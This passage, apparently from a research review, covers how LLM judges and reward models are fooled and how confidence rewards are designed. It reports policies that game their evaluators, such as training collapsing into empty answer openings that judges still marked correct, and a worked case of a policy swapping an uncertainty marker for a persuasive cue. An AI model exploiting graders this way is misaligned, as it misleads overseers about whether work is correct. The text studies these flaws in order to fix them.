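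Gemini 3.6 Flash, the best of three larger models that the researchers tested without training, averaged 78.6. The comparison favors the small judge, which had learned from examples what counts as a pass or a fail in each dataset. Gemini still did better at checking the values that agents pass to tools.

These pairs train the judge to respond to changes in content. They don't test whether it ignores a confident tone, because the method adds no ties and the researchers tried to hold style constant within each pair.

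### Answers with nothing in them

The crudest unsupported assertion is a response that announces an answer but never gives one. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding such responses when a training run collapsed. Their policy had stopped solving problems and was writing only short, empty openings. The LLM judge kept marking these as correct, even though it had the reference answer in its prompt and only needed to compare the response with it.

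The researchers also tested other judges with a set of empty responses. On a broad collection of questions, GPT-4o accepted about 10% of these responses and the open model Qwen2.5-72B accepted 51%. Asking judges to reason first or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help.

The researchers trained the judge to reject solution openings that contain no reasoning. They started from 160,000 graded responses, took 20,000 of the questions, and had GPT-4o-mini write a new worked solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task, and labelled it wrong. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on all 180,000 examples.

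The new judges accepted almost none of the empty responses, even though the researchers had kept the test phrases out of the training data. An earlier judge trained only on the 160,000 graded responses still accepted some phrases more than 10% of the time on one benchmark. The added examples didn't make the smaller judge too strict. On 500 responses that people had graded, its agreement with the human grades was 0.90 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

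This is good evidence that a small set of negative examples can generalise to new wording. But the examples all come from the start of a response, and Zhao and colleagues leave phrases at the end, such as claims to have verified the result, for future work. A full but wrong solution that ends with "I have checked this" is harder to grade than an empty one, because the judge has to find the mistake.

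### Making confidence costly when it is wrong

Training on pairs changes what an evaluator rewards in an answer. A developer can also leave the answer unchanged and adjust the reward the policy gets for claiming certainty.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) attached random confidence scores to answers and found that reward models gave higher rewards to answers with higher confidence scores, whether the answers were good or bad. They proposed two corrections for this bias, both for policies that end their answers with a confidence score when asked.

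The first retrains the reward model. It takes an answer that people chose and one that they rejected, and makes a copy of each with a high score and a copy with a low score. The loss is:

L = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

This rewards high confidence in chosen answers and low confidence in rejected ones.

The second leaves the reward model as it is and adjusts the reward during training. The developer removes the confidence score from the answer, gets the reward r for what remains, and compares it with a running average r̄ of recent rewards:

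adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Here s is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. If an answer scores one point above average, full confidence adds one point and zero confidence subtracts one. If it scores one point below average, the signs reverse.

The researchers trained Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B policies with both corrections and tested them on six datasets. Both corrections gave lower calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) than standard training. On one set of mathematics problems, retraining the reward model reduced the error by 6.4 points and raised accuracy by 2.7. These measurements come from policies after training, so they are better evidence than scores on a fixed set of answers.

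Neither correction needs an answer key, but this has two drawbacks. First, they use human preference or an above-average score as a stand-in for correctness, so any framing that raises the reward model's score also justifies more confidence. Second, the adjusted reward favours extreme confidence levels. Suppose right answers score 1, wrong ones score 0, the running average is 0.5, and a policy's answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% confidence earns 0.62 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.70.

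### Rewards that make honesty the best policy

A reward that uses the correct answer can avoid both problems. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, rewarded a stated confidence p with 2p − p² if the answer was right and −p² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward is:

q(2p − p²) − (1 − q)p² = 2pq − p²

The expected reward is highest when the policy's stated confidence, p, equals its probability of being correct, q. A policy with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average by stating 60% confidence, 0.20 by claiming certainty, and nothing by stating zero confidence. The highest expected reward is q², so the policy also earns more by being correct more often.

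After training with this rule, the model's calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Before training, its confidence was above 0.7 on 89% of its wrong answers, compared with 4% afterwards.

The same paper, from April 2026, tests a simpler signal. The policy can insert a marker in its reasoning when it is unsure of a fact, and its reward depends on whether it used the marker and whether its final answer was right.

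| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +5 | +3.5 |
| Wrong | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of being right is p, an unmarked answer scores 5p − 2(1 − p), or 7p − 2, on average. A marked answer scores 3.5p on average. Marking gives a higher average score when 3.5p is greater than 7p − 2, so when p is below 4/7, or about 57%.

| Chance of being right | Average reward, no marker | Average reward, marker |
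|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.3 | 3.15 |
| 57% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 10% | −1.3 | 0.35 |

In either column, the policy earns more by being right, so it gains nothing by answering badly and relying on the marker. It receives a further penalty if it uses the marker more than twice.

A developer can move the threshold by changing the scoring. Marking an answer lowers its score by 1.5 points if it is right and raises it by 2 if it is wrong. The threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. For medical advice, a developer might want a warning whenever the chance of being right is below 80%. The gain would then have to be 6 points, so an unmarked wrong answer would score −6 instead of −2.

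After training, average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but much of this gain may come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The grader looked for a final answer in a required form, and the share of responses that ended with one rose from 58.9% to 99.9%. If the grader counted all other responses as wrong, the original model was right in about 30% of the responses that did end with one.

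The share of wrong answers that carried a marker rose from 38% to 59%, so about two in five still had no warning. At 28.5% accuracy, a model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones would earn the most reward by marking every answer. The trained model was therefore still too confident by the standard of its own reward.

### Who decides that an answer is wrong?

These rewards teach a policy to predict the grader's verdict, which matches the truth only if the grader is reliable. Guo and colleagues used questions with known answers, but much of the work that LLM judges grade has no answer key. For that work, a judge's susceptibility to framing would distort the reward.

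Suppose a policy correctly estimates that its answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the lenient judge from an earlier example evaluates it. The judge accepts 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. When a persuasive cue accompanies the answer, those rates rise to 90% and 47%. Without the cue, the chance of acceptance is 50%, so the policy should use its marker. With the cue, the chance is about 64%, so the policy gets more reward by dropping the marker and adding the cue, although its answer is no more likely to be right.

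A scoring rule for confidence therefore can't replace an evaluator that checks evidence, because the rule only works with such an evaluator, or at least with a sample of answers that somebody has checked.

### Do the gains carry over?

A method that corrects one bias may not correct another. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter bias detector, which reads a judge's verdict and writes a critique for the judge to consider. The detector's training covered four biases (position, length, majority opinion and emotional tone), and the paper tested it on three new ones. In each pair of answers, the wrong one had invented citations, assertive wording or professional formatting, and the right one was plain or hesitant. The table shows how often, on average, three judges picked the right answer.

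| What the wrong answer had | No correction | Trained detector | Warning in the prompt | Judge reviews its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 67.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% | 77.5% |
| Assertive wording | 94.7% | 94.0% | 97.1% | 97.3% |
| Professional formatting | 94.7% | 92.5% | 94.1% | 97.1% |

The detector made a judge worse in five of nine cases, and Yin and colleagues conclude that its training didn't transfer reliably. All five cases involved wording or formatting, where the judges already did well. For invented citations, the detector helped all three judges, though a simple warning helped more. A detector trained on the new biases would probably have done better.

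In this test, as in several of the training sets above, the suspicious feature is always on the wrong answer. The figures therefore can't show whether a warning also makes judges discount good citations. Brown and colleagues found a similar side effect, where their warning made a judge learn less from true reviews.

Lamparth and colleagues proved that scores on fixed answers can't show whether an evaluator's gain survives once a policy is trained against it. Srivastava and colleagues ran a partial test by using Crome to pick the best of up to 32 responses from a model. GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick to an ordinary reward model's in 45% of cases and the reverse in 22%, with the rest tied. Crome's lead grew as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 32, which is encouraging. But the model never learns from the picks, and picking from 32 can make a given response at most 32 times as likely, a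 limit that training doesn't have.

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) used a reward model to find its own mistakes. One policy wrote good responses worded to score low, and another wrote bad responses worded to score high. The researchers added the resulting failures to the training data and trained a new reward model. Policies trained against it wrote text about as readable, varied and useful as before.

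That shows the repair did no obvious harm, but it doesn't show that policies couldn't exploit the new reward model. The researchers tested its robustness with padding, capital letters, repetition and misspellings, but not with false claims. Their search method could still work well on unsupported assertions, because it looks for whatever the current reward model gets wrong and doesn't need a list of known biases.

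Of the recent work, *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (2026) trains most directly on evidence, but it trains investigators, not judges. It fine-tuned a model to read case files and name a cause only when the file supports one. The share of the model's causal claims backed by evidence it had read rose from 26% to 78%. The share of its answers that overstated the case fell from 97% to 35%, according to an LLM judge, although a different judge put the final figure at 11%.

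The fine-tuned model named the correct cause 56% of the time, only slightly up from 54%. Gemini did so 84% of the time, but only 9% of its answers were both right about the cause and free of overstatement, compared with 43% for the fine-tuned model. Gemini also named a cause in 17 of 41 cases that the official investigators had left undetermined. The fine-tuned model left 15 of those 17 undetermined.

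Restraint and skill therefore seem to require separate training, and an evaluator would need both. The fine-tuned model also named the specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open. A judge with the same weakness could refuse credit for an unsupported claim without showing the policy what evidence would have earned it.
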